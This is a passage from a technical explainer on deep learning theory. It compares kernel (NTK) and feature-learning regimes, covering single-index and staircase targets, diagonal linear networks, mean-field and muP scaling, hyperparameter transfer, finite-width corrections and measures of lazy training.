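A neuron's weight vector $w$ starts out random, so if it has length 1, its overlap with the hidden direction, $s=w\cdot u$, is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. If the network's output starts near zero, the first gradient step moves $w$ in proportion to the average of $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$ over the examples. Part of this average points along $u$ and has size of order $s^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the degree of the lowest non-constant component of $\varphi$. This requires the nonlinearity $\sigma$ to have a component of degree $k$ too. The rest of the average includes random noise of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of examples. One large step points $w$ towards $u$ if the part along $u$ is larger than the noise, which requires about $d^k$ examples.

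| Lowest component of the target | Pull towards $u$ | Examples for one good step | In 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | $d$ | 1,000 |
| Quadratic | $1/\sqrt d$ | $d^2$ | 1 million |
| Cubic | $1/d$ | $d^3$ | 1 billion |

For the pure cubic, a single step needs as many examples as the kernel, but repeated steps need fewer in total. With somewhat more than $d^2$ fresh examples, one step raises the overlap above its starting value. The pull grows as the square of the overlap, so a few more batches of this size align the neuron. This rough calculation gives about a million examples for the network, compared with hundreds of millions for the kernel.

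The gain is larger if the target also has a linear part, as $\varphi(z)=z^3-2z$ does. A network can then find $u$ from on the order of 1,000 examples. Once its neurons point along $u$, it only has to fit a curve in one variable, which takes a number of examples that doesn't depend on $d$. The kernel also learns the linear part from on the order of 1,000 examples, but this doesn't help it learn the cubic part, because the similarities it assigns between inputs are fixed.

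Several theorems make this argument precise. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022), by Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi, analyses a two-layer network that takes one large gradient step on its hidden weights and then trains its output layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a polynomial of degree $k$ that depends on $r$ directions. About $d^2r+dr^k$ examples are enough to learn the target, which is again about a million for a cubic in one direction. The theorem requires the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over inputs, to be non-zero along every relevant direction. This excludes $z^3-3z$, whose second derivative, $6z$, averages to zero, but includes $z^3-3z+z^2$.

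The benefit of a gradient step on the hidden weights depends on its size. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), Jimmy Ba and colleagues let the input dimension, the width and the number of examples grow in proportion, and trained the output layer after one such step. A small step improved the features, but the network still couldn't beat the best linear predictor. With a sufficiently large step, it beat both that predictor and a wide range of rotation-invariant kernels for certain single-index targets.

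A single neuron can need even fewer examples if the target is also a single neuron with the same nonlinearity. Misiakiewicz and Montanari present a theorem for this case, which requires the nonlinearity to be smooth, bounded and strictly increasing. Gradient descent then finds the only minimum, and about $d\log d$ examples in $d$ dimensions (7,000 when $d = 1{,}000$) are enough for the neuron to generalise. These conditions exclude both the ReLU and the cubic, but the theorem still shows that lazy training can make a wide network perform worse than a single neuron.

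### Targets that build a staircase

Some targets involve several unknown coordinates, and a network can find them one after another. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied such targets in *The Merged-Staircase Property* (2022). Their inputs are strings of $d$ random bits, each equal to 1 or −1, and the target depends on only a few of them. An example is

$$y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

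The term $x_1$ gives a strong initial gradient, so training quickly increases the hidden weights on the first bit. A neuron that responds to $x_1$ then also receives a strong gradient for $x_2$ through the product $x_1x_2$. Once it has learned both, the term $x_1x_2x_3$ gives it a gradient for $x_3$. Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network that can move its hidden weights and trains on fresh data at each step needs only a number of examples proportional to $d$ to learn nearly all targets whose terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. This condition is also necessary, and the product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone doesn't satisfy it.

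The earlier terms don't help a rotation-invariant kernel learn the last one. The kernel has the same eigenvalue for all 166,167,000 products of three bits, so it needs on the order of $d^3$ examples whether or not the target contains the earlier terms.

### The same model with a different answer

The comparisons so far concern how much data each method needs. Initialisation can also determine which function a model learns from the same data. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed this exactly for a model called a diagonal linear network:

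$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d(a_i^2-b_i^2)\,x_i=\sum_{i=1}^d\beta_i x_i.$$

The network can express only linear functions of its input, with coefficients $\beta_i=a_i^2-b_i^2$, but it is not linear in its parameters. Every $a_i$ and $b_i$ starts at the same value $\alpha$, so the initial output is zero. Because the output is quadratic in the weights, a large $\alpha$ has the same effect as a large output scale and makes training lazy.

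Under gradient flow on the squared loss, each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size. The weights therefore grow or shrink exponentially, and at any time

$$\beta_i=2\alpha^2\sinh(h_i),\qquad h_i=\sum_j\nu_j x_{ji},$$

where $x_{ji}$ is coordinate $i$ of training input $j$, and $\nu_j$ depends on the accumulated error on that example. If $\alpha$ is large, the $h_i$ stay small and $\sinh(h_i)$ is nearly equal to $h_i$. The coefficients are then a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the only such solution that fits the data is the one with the smallest sum of squares $\sum_i\beta_i^2$, known as the minimum-L2 solution. If $\alpha$ is small, the $h_i$ must become large, and the exponential growth strongly favours the coordinates where $h_i$ is largest. In the limit this gives a solution with the smallest sum of absolute values $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, the minimum-L1 solution,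 which tends to be sparse.

One training example, with input $(2,1)$ and answer 2, is enough to show the difference. Every pair of coefficients with $2\beta_1+\beta_2=2$ fits it exactly.

| Starting weight $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Prediction for the input $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

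All four models have the same form, the same loss and zero training error, yet their predictions for a new input differ by a factor of 40. Training the lazy model for longer wouldn't change this, because it already fits its data.

For any $\alpha$, Woodworth and colleagues proved that gradient flow picks the solution that minimises

$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2.$$

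The function $q$ behaves like $z^2/4$ near zero and like $|z|\log|z|$ far from it, so the penalty shifts from L2 to L1 as $\alpha$ shrinks. No fixed kernel imposes an L1 penalty, because kernel penalties always come from an inner product. The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that training reaches zero error.

The difference matters most when only a few of many coordinates are relevant. Woodworth and colleagues considered Gaussian inputs and a target with $r$ non-zero coefficients out of $d$. The minimum-L1 solution generalises well from on the order of $r\log d$ examples, while the minimum-L2 solution needs on the order of $d$. If five of 1,000 coordinates are relevant, that is about 35 examples for L1 and 1,000 for L2, ignoring constants.

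Reaching the L1 limit can require an extremely small $\alpha$. If the training input in the example were $(2,1.8)$, the smaller coefficient would shrink only as $\alpha^{0.2}$, so reducing it to 0.01 would take an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-10}$. Small starting weights also slow training, because the point where all weights are zero is a saddle. Depth makes the limit easier to reach. If the model raises its weights to the third or a higher power instead of squaring them, $\alpha$ only has to be polynomially rather than exponentially small. Woodworth and colleagues report that standard initialisations of deep nonlinear networks put them at the edge of the kernel regime, where they can generalise well without serious optimisation problems.

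The diagonal network has an advantage only when the target is sparse in the model's coordinates. If we rotate the inputs so that the same function depends a little on every coordinate, the L1 penalty no longer favours that function. The example shows that the regime changes the inductive bias, but the new bias doesn't suit every problem. In the single-index case, by contrast, a network can find a direction that doesn't line up with any coordinate.

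### When a kernel keeps up

The lower bound of Ghorbani and colleagues depends on inputs that spread evenly in all directions, and natural data rarely do. Suppose the 1,000-dimensional inputs lie on a sphere in a ten-dimensional subspace that contains $u$. The number of cubic modes falls from 167 million to 210, so a kernel can learn the target from a modest dataset even if the subspace isn't known in advance. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), by the same researchers, covers less extreme cases and proves that the kernel's disadvantage shrinks when the inputs vary most in the directions that determine the answer. Adding high-frequency noise to images, which makes the inputs vary more evenly, hurt kernels more than networks.

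An architecture can also supply the structure, so that the kernel suits the task before training begins. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the exponential difficulty of learning in high dimensions when the target is local, that is, when it depends on small neighbourhoods of the input. The kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant and doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so we can infer little from its lower bound about the kernels of convolutional networks.

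Feature learning helps little when the target is simple for the initial kernel. For example, a linear function of $d$ coordinates has $d$ unknown coefficients, so any method without further information about them needs on the order of $d$ examples, and kernel regression already learns the function with that many.

Blake Bordelon, Alexander Atanasov and Cengiz Pehlevan found a similar boundary for scaling laws in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2025). In their solvable model, the error falls as a power of training time. Feature learning doesn't change the exponent for targets that the initial NTK can represent with a finite norm. For harder targets, it raises the exponent from $\beta$ to $2\beta/(1+\beta)$, where $\beta$ is below 1. If $\beta=0.2$, halving the error takes 32 times as much training in the kernel regime and 8 times as much with feature learning. Experiments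 with fully connected networks, and with convolutional networks on images, supported this distinction between easier and harder targets. The improvement is in how quickly error falls with training time and compute, while Vyas and colleagues measured how quickly it falls with the amount of data.

Networks that learn features also struggle with some targets, such as the parity function given by the product of ten unknown bits out of $d = 1{,}000$. At the start of training, the gradient that would identify the relevant bits is of order $d^{-9/2}$, or about $3\times10^{-14}$, and there is no staircase of simpler terms to learn first. Ordinary gradient training would need an enormous amount of data to detect such a small signal, so a network may fail to learn the function even if it could easily represent it. The obstacle is gradient descent, since linear algebra can find the ten bits from slightly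 more than 1,000 examples when the labels are noiseless.

Theorists have not yet combined these cases into a general theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues say that predictions based on linearised networks often overestimate how much data a task requires. They cite exact results from 2025 on the training and scaling laws of two-layer networks with quadratic nonlinearities, and work up to 2026 in which hidden weights grow in the relevant subspace. But each of these models captures only part of nonlinear learning, and most assume Gaussian inputs or a target of a known form. The theorems show that feature learning can greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but they don't predict the reduction for a given natural dataset.

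## Was the error infinite width itself, or how the limit was taken?

The infinite-width limit lacks feature learning because of how theorists took it. If we divide a network's output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ and raise the learning rate to match, neurons move by order one at any width, and even an infinitely wide network learns features. A scaling rule based on this idea lets engineers tune large models with less compute. But the new limit has no simple formula for what a network learns, and it doesn't fully explain networks that are narrow compared with the size of their training set.

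### Dividing by n

Take the one-hidden-layer network again, with weights of order one, but put a factor of $1/n$ in front of the sum:

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

The output's derivative with respect to each weight is now of order $1/n$. At the old learning rate, each weight would move by order $1/n$, and the $n$ neurons would together change the output by order $n\times\frac1n\times\frac1n=\frac1n$. A very wide network would then learn almost nothing in a fixed time. Multiplying the learning rate by $n$ fixes this. Each weight then moves by order one, each neuron changes the output by order $1/n$, and the total change is of order one.

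The earlier example with linear neurons, in which every $a_j$ starts at 1 and the output has to rise from 0 to 4, has an exact solution under this scaling too.

| | Factor $1/\sqrt n$, $n=100$ | Factor $1/\sqrt n$, $n=10{,}000$ | Factor $1/n$, any width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final $a_j$ where $w_j$ started at 1 | 1.215 | 1.020 | 2.850 |
| Final $a_j$ where $w_j$ started at −1 | 0.823 | 0.980 | 0.351 |
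| Growth of the kernel | 7.7% | 0.08% | 312% |

With the factor $1/n$, the output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how the weights are distributed:

$$f(x)=\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\mu_t(a,w).$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution of the neurons' weights at time $t$. Each neuron's movement depends on its own weights and on the network's errors, which all neurons share. At infinite width, one can therefore track the distribution instead of individual neurons, and the distribution changes deterministically. Physicists call this a mean-field description because it replaces the interactions among many objects with their average effect. Four groups worked out the mean-field limit for two-layer networks in 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

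Chizat and Bach also proved that if the initial neurons cover all directions and the network meets some technical conditions, the distribution of neurons can only converge to a global minimum of the loss. Unlike the kernel theorems, this result doesn't give a rate of convergence or a sufficient width.

### Which scalings are possible?

There are many other ways to take the limit. Suppose the factor in front of the sum is $n^{-p}$ and the learning rate is proportional to $n^{q}$. By the same count, each weight moves by order $n^{q-p}$ and the output changes by order $n^{1+q-2p}$. The initial output is of order $n^{1/2-p}$ because its terms have random signs.

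Nothing may grow without bound as $n$ increases, which requires $p\ge\frac12$, $q\le p$ and $q\le 2p-1$. The output must also change during training, which requires $q=2p-1$. Each weight then moves by order $n^{p-1}$, and since $q\le p$, $p$ can be at most 1.

| Factor in front of the sum | Learning rate | Initial output | Movement of each weight | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 1 | 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | Kernel |
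| $n^{-3/4}$ | $n^{1/2}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | Kernel |
| $n^{-1}$ | $n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 1 | Feature learning |
| $n^{-5/4}$ | at most $n^{5/4}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ | at most 1 | The output never changes |

For any $p$ below 1, the movement shrinks to zero as the network widens, so the linearisation becomes exact. Only $p=1$ allows feature learning. No limit lies in between, because a power of $n$ either stays constant or vanishes. At finite width, however, the transition is gradual. With $p=\frac34$, each weight still moves by about 0.1 at width 10,000, and this falls to 0.01 only at width 100 million.

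Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding result for fully connected networks of any depth. They gave each layer one exponent for the size of its initial weights and another for a multiplier in front of them, plus an exponent for the learning rate. Some choices of exponents are unstable (activations or outputs blow up) or trivial (the output never changes). Every other choice leads to either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, but not both.

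Yang and Hu's theorem that a network can't both learn features and be in the kernel regime doesn't follow from their definitions alone. They define feature learning by whether the last hidden layer's activations change during training, and the kernel regime by whether the output follows an equation with a fixed kernel. A linear network in which only the first layer trains satisfies both definitions. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming a tanh nonlinearity or a smooth approximation of the ReLU. It also assumes that the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width.

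The theorem rules out some ways of improving on the kernel theory. No scaling in this family has an infinite-width limit that adds higher-order Taylor terms to the NTK model, the approach Vyas and colleagues tested with a quadratic model. Bayesian updating of a Gaussian process doesn't describe the feature-learning limits either, because in these limits the initial output is zero for every input and the trained network is the same for every random start.

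The kernel limits also make pretraining useless. If a network is trained on one task, then given a new output layer and trained on another, the second task gains nothing from the first because the hidden features haven't changed. Yang and Hu proved that this remains true even if the whole network continues to train. They called the lack of feature learning a fatal weakness of the NTK as a model of practical networks, since so much of deep learning's success depends on pretraining. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) extended the classification to adaptive optimisers such as Adam. For these optimisers, a nonlinear counterpart replaces the kernel regime, and pretraining is equally useless in it.

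### A scaling rule for deep networks

The factor $1/n$ can't be used in every layer of a deep network. Before training, the input to a hidden neuron is a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, which has size $\sqrt n$. Dividing it by $n$ would make the signal vanish as it passes through the layers. The standard parameterisation therefore gives hidden and output weights an initial size of $1/\sqrt n$, which keeps the activations at order one.

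After a training step, however, the weights are correlated with the activations they multiply. The terms then add up instead of cancelling, and the sum grows like $n$. Yang, Hu and colleagues give a very small example in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). The network is $f(x)=\sum_j v_ju_jx$, with each $u_j$ of order one and each $v_j$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. One step at learning rate 1 gives

$$v_j\to v_j+\theta u_j,\qquad u_j\to u_j+\theta v_j,$$

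where $\theta$ depends on the error. The new output contains the term $\theta\sum_ju_j^2$, which is about $\theta n$, so it blows up as the network widens. A learning rate of $1/n$ prevents this, but then each $u_j$ moves only by order $n^{-3/2}$, and the hidden layer stays frozen in the limit. Yang and Hu proved that the standard parameterisation always has this problem. The networks that common software produces by default therefore also become lazy if one widens them far enough at a learning rate they can tolerate.

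The solution is to scale each layer differently. In the example, let each $v_j$ start at order $1/n$, with a learning rate of $1/n$ for $v$ and $n$ for $u$. Then each $u_j$ moves by $n\theta v_j$, which is of order one, and the output also changes by order one. Yang and Hu extended this rule to deep networks as the maximal update parameterisation, or muP. It is the only stable scaling in their family in which every layer's updates, and the initial output weights, affect the result as strongly as possible. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

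The table shows how each quantity depends on the width, with the standard parameterisation in brackets where it differs.

| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of initial weights | 1 | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ ($1/n$) |
| Learning rate, plain gradient descent | $n$ (1) | 1 | $1/n$ (1) |
| Learning rate, Adam | 1 | $1/n$ (1) | $1/n$ (1) |

The learning rates for Adam differ because Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. If each of the $n$ weights entering a hidden neuron moves by $\eta$ in the direction that helps, the neuron's input changes by order $n\eta$, so $\eta$ must shrink like $1/n$. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also need a change to how they compare pairs of vectors. They usually divide the vectors' inner product by the square root of the vectors' dimension, but in muP they divide it by the dimension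 itself.

Hidden weights in muP start at size $1/\sqrt n$ and move by order $1/n$, so each one changes by a vanishing fraction of its size. The activations still change by order one, because the changes in $n$ weights add up. So small relative changes in a deep network's weights don't prove that its training is lazy.

### Computing the new limit

To derive the limit, Yang and Hu wrote the whole training run as a sequence of simple operations: multiplying by random matrices, applying nonlinear functions and taking averages. At large width, the entries of any activation vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, so one can track these distributions from step to step instead of tracking the neurons.

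The difficulty is that training uses each hidden weight matrix $W$ on the way forward and its transpose on the way back. For a vector $z$, entry $i$ of $WW^{\top}z$ equals

$$z_i\sum_k W_{ik}^2+\sum_k\sum_{l\ne i}W_{ik}W_{lk}z_l.$$

If the entries of $W$ have variance $1/n$, the first sum tends to 1, so the result is $z_i$ plus random noise. If the backward pass used an independent random matrix, only the noise would remain. Yang and Hu had to track all such leftover terms throughout training. They checked the results against networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 for a few training steps, and the loss curves agreed.

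Computing the exact limit soon becomes impractical for nonlinear networks. Even when the nonlinearity is a polynomial, the degree of the expressions doubles with every training step, reaching at least about a thousand after ten steps, and the computation takes more than exponential time. The NTK limit, by contrast, has a simple formula for its final prediction.

For their larger experiments, Yang and Hu therefore used networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. The infinite-width limit of such a network is easy to compute because it behaves exactly like a finite network whose width is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. These networks can express only linear functions, but they can still learn features.

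The first experiment used word2vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. With good vectors, one can solve analogy questions, such as which word relates to "queen" as "man" does to "woman". Yang and Hu trained word2vec on two collections of text from Wikipedia, text8 and the larger fil9.

| Network | Correct analogies, text8 | Correct analogies, fil9 |
|---|---|---|
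| NTK limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| muP, width 256 | 41.6% | 54.2% |
| muP, width 1,024 | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| muP, infinite width | 43.3% | 56.5% |

The zeros follow from the theory because the word vectors remain random in the NTK limit, so each answer is a random choice from more than 70,000 words. The muP rows are more informative because they show the finite networks approaching the limit from below. Quadrupling the width removed more than half of the remaining gap on both datasets.

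The second experiment tested few-shot learning on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network was first trained on many similar tasks to find weights that adapt quickly. It was then given one example of each of five new characters and had to classify further examples, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The kernel limit of the linear network reached 41.7%, while a muP network with only eight hidden neurons reached 64.5%. The infinite-width muP network also clearly beat the kernel limit of a ReLU network, so learned linear features worked better than fixed nonlinear ones on this task.

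Yang and Hu chose both tasks because they suit feature learning particularly well. The experiments show that infinitely wide networks can learn useful features, but the networks tested were linear with one hidden layer, much simpler than a modern language model.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

People mainly use muP to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as the learning rate. The best values usually depend on the model's size, and trying many values on a very large model is too expensive.

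A sum of $n$ independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, shows why the parameterisation matters. Suppose the sum is multiplied by a constant $c$, and some process works best when the result has a typical size of 1. The best constant is then $c=1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.0625 for $n=256$ and 0.011 for $n=8{,}192$. Someone who tuned $c$ on the small problem and copied it to the large one would use a value 5.7 times too large. If they instead wrote $c=\beta/\sqrt n$ and tuned $\beta$, the best $\beta$ would be 1 in both cases.

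The parameterisation muP does the same for neural networks. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues describe how to set up a large model in muP, tune a small version of it, and copy the hyperparameters to the large one. They tested muP on ReLU networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. In the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between width 256 and width 8,192, and the best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest. In muP, the best rate stayed nearly the same across widths.

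They also applied the procedure to language models. They tuned a model with 13 million parameters and copied its settings to BERT-large, a Google model with 350 million, which then beat its published performance. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They then copied settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, the size of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and again beat the published numbers. This time the tuning took 7% of the compute used for the training run. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of muP, since the published models may have differed in other ways. The learning-rate tests are cleaner evidence because the two sets of networks differ only in their parameterisation.

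The theory covers transfer across width. *Tensor Programs V* also reports transfer across depth, batch size, training time and sequence length, but the evidence for these is purely empirical and comes only from transformers. Regularisation settings such as dropout and weight decay don't transfer, because they depend on how much a model overfits. The method may therefore be insufficient for fine-tuning a model on a small dataset.

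A well-defined infinite-width limit isn't enough for hyperparameters to transfer across widths. The standard parameterisation has such a limit if the learning rate shrinks like $1/n$, but it is a kernel limit, so a narrow network that learns features needs different hyperparameters from a very wide one that doesn't. Even with the best learning rate at each width, wide transformers in the standard parameterisation did worse than muP transformers of the same size, and sometimes worse than narrower ones.

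### Extending the limit to depth

Most modern deep networks are residual. With $D$ blocks and a factor $s$ in front of each,

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+s\,F(h_l;\theta_l).$$

The vector $h_l$ is the signal after $l$ blocks, and $\theta_l$ holds the weights of the next block. As the network gets deeper, $s$ has to shrink to keep the signal from growing without bound. The two main choices are $s=1/\sqrt D$ and $s=1/D$.

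If training is to change the final signal by order one, and the blocks' contributions add up, each block has to contribute a change of order $1/D$. With $s=1/\sqrt D$, the function $F$ in each block then changes only by order $1/\sqrt D$, which vanishes as the network deepens, so each block becomes nearly linear in its own weights. With $s=1/D$, each $F$ has to change by order one. The $1/\sqrt D$ scaling makes the blocks lazy for the same reason that the factor $1/\sqrt n$ makes neurons lazy, although the network as a whole can still learn features.

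In 2025, Dey and colleagues proposed a parameterisation based on $s=1/D$. They called it CompleteP because it aims for complete feature learning in every layer and for hyperparameters that transfer across depth as well as width. Simon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and they consider it an open question which limit is more important to study. As with width, theorists have to decide how to take the limit.

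### Finite width and the order of limits

Another approach keeps the NTK limit and calculates corrections for finite width. Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida developed it with Boris Hanin in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022). They call it an effective theory, the physics term for a simplified description that holds at a particular scale. In networks without residual connections, the size of the corrections depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width.

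A linear network at initialisation shows where this ratio comes from. Suppose it has $D$ layers of width $n$ and weights with variance $1/n$. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $2/n$. After $D$ layers, the mean is still 1, but the variance has grown to

$$\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^D-1\;\approx\;e^{2D/n}-1.$$

At width 1,000, the variance is about 0.02 for 10 layers, 0.22 for 100 layers and 6.4 for 1,000 layers. Taking the width to infinity first makes the variance zero at any depth, while taking the depth to infinity first makes it infinite at any width. "An infinitely large network" is therefore a meaningful description only if we specify the ratio of depth to width.

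In Roberts and Yaida's theory, the kernel changes during training by an amount proportional to the network's ratio of depth to width, so feature learning is an effect of finite width. When the ratio is close to zero, the network is nearly a kernel machine. When it is large, the network varies so much between random starts that the theory breaks down and training becomes unreliable. The theory is most useful between these extremes. In the mean-field limit, however, the change in features does not shrink as width grows, which makes that limit a more natural starting point for networks whose kernels change a great deal.

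The amount of data raises the same problem. Infinite-width theorems usually fix the training set and let the width grow, but Simon and colleagues point out that practical networks have far fewer neurons per layer than training examples. Even the widest network in the CIFAR-10 learning-rate test had 8,192 neurons per layer and 50,000 training images. A model that becomes infinitely large while its dataset stays fixed can fit all its training data, so this limit can't explain how language models improve with size. Simon and colleagues expect that explaining this will require limits in which model and dataset grow together.

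The double-descent factor $p/(p-m)$, for $p$ features and $m$ noisy examples, shows how much the choice of limit can matter. The factor goes to 1 if $p$ goes to infinity while $m$ stays fixed, but it stays at 11 if both grow with $p=1.1\,m$.

The effect of width can also depend on training time. Yang and Hu's classification assumes a fixed number of steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues studied a simple model in which a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows like $\log n$. The results are compatible, because at infinite width the network never leaves the regime. But $\log n$ grows so slowly that a real network could leave it quickly.

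These problems also affect the explanation of why muP works. The theory implies that the best hyperparameters converge as the width grows, but not how quickly. Transfer is useful only if they have nearly converged at the width of the small model, and in practice they often have. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the asymptotic theory doesn't fully account for this. They cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly under muP and approximately determine the best hyperparameters.

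Nikhil Vyas and colleagues directly compared feature-learning networks of different widths in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (2023), with mixed results. On an easier image task, sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same loss curves and made nearly the same predictions on individual inputs throughout training. On ImageNet and in language modelling, the networks agreed early on, but differences between widths grew as training continued. Part of the difference was random variation between initializations, which averaging several networks removes. But averages of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrowness also made performance systematically worse.

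### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of this research rests on the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinitely large ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare this to solving a heat-flow equation on a computer, which divides space and time into small steps and gets closer to the exact solution as the steps shrink. In this analogy, width and depth would correspond to space and time, and a finite network would need less computation but lose some accuracy.

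To falsify the hypothesis, someone would have to show that finite size has a general benefit that can't be achieved in any other way. Networks of intermediate width did best in Vyas and colleagues' 2022 kernel experiments, but this doesn't show such a benefit, because those networks used the NTK parameterisation, in which widening a network suppresses feature learning. The mean-field and muP limits restore feature learning at infinite width, so finite size isn't the only way to get it. For the same reason, Roberts and Yaida's theory, in which feature learning depends on finite width, doesn't falsify the hypothesis either.

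This reply also shows that the hypothesis would be hard to refute, because whenever a finite network beats a given limit, its defenders can look for a better one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. A precise version would have to specify the limit in advance, including the ratios between width, depth, data and training time, and predict how the error shrinks as a network approaches it.

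### Did practitioners need the theory?

The usefulness of muP is also in dispute. *Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong post about Simon and colleagues' paper, argues that research on learning dynamics has had little practical benefit and has mostly explained already known phenomena. The reviewer accepts hyperparameter scaling rules such as muP as the notable exception. But one can also find such rules by experiment or derive them from simple toy models, and deep learning engineers had told the reviewer that these theories weren't useful for large language models.

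The point about toy models is largely right. The two-layer version of muP follows from counting powers of $n$, and *Tensor Programs V* uses a linear network to explain the rule. The proofs show, as the toy models don't, that the same count holds throughout training in deep nonlinear networks and that no other scaling in the family updates every layer fully. The argument that experiments would have been enough is weaker. Engineers had long tried to guess the settings of large models from small ones, with what *Tensor Programs V* calls hit-or-miss results. Trying different learning rates can't fix a parameterisation in which several layers need different scalings at once. The engineers' testimony is second-hand, and it's unclear from the post which models they worked on or whether they used muP without thinking of it as theory.

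Three days later, the reviewer partly retracted this judgement in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had regarded muP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but had since learned that it grew out of earlier work at Google Brain on how signals pass through random networks. The reviewer now credited the field with at least one tradition that had made cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice, but still thought theorists were far from explaining why trained networks generalise or which features they learn. In the comments, the reviewer agreed that muP alone has little relevance to safety. Its scaling rule makes training work at any width by keeping activations and updates at the right size, but the rule is the same whatever the network learns.

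## How can one tell which regime a network trains in?

One can tell which regime a network trains in by measuring how far its parameters, kernel and predictions depart from the linearisation. Any one of these measurements can mislead, so a reliable answer needs more than one. The answer applies only to the training done so far, because a network can train lazily at first and learn features later. Standard image classifiers leave the lazy regime, as their steeply rising curvature shows. Fine-tuning a language model on a few examples can be nearly linear, but the linearisation is then around pretrained weights, whose features come from earlier training.

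### Five measurements

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure feature learning. Four common measurements need only one training run. Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_T$ be the parameters before and after training, $\mathbf K_0$ and $\mathbf K_T$ the kernel matrices at those times on a set of inputs, and $y$ the correct answers for those inputs. The norm of a vector or matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

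| Measurement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Relative parameter change | $\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert\,/\,\lVert\theta_0\rVert$ |
| Relative kernel change | $\lVert\mathbf K_T-\mathbf K_0\rVert\,/\,\lVert\mathbf K_0\rVert$ |
| Kernel-target alignment | $y^{\top}\mathbf K y\,/\,(\lVert\mathbf K\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert^2)$ |
| Linearisation error | gap between $f(x;\theta_T)$ and $f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta_T)$, as a share of the total change in output |

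The fifth measurement is the response to the output scale $\alpha$, which takes several runs.

The two-parameter model $f=\alpha(aw-1)$ illustrates three of them. As before, $a$ and $w$ start at 1 and the output has to rise from 0 to 4.

| Output scale $\alpha$ | Parameter change | Kernel change | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124% | 400% | 38% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

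All three agree here, but they can disagree in larger models. Parameter change is the easiest to measure and the least reliable. Under muP, for example, a wide network learns features even though its hidden weights barely change relative to their size. Conversely, if a model is linear in its parameters, they can change by any amount and the model will still match its linearisation.

Kernel change is a more direct measure, but its size can be a poor guide to its effect. If the whole kernel doubles, training speeds up, but the final prediction of kernel regression stays the same because the factor cancels. By contrast, for the MNIST batch that Jacot and colleagues analysed, doubling just the second-largest eigenvalue would change the kernel matrix by only about 2%, but the network would learn the corresponding component twice as fast.

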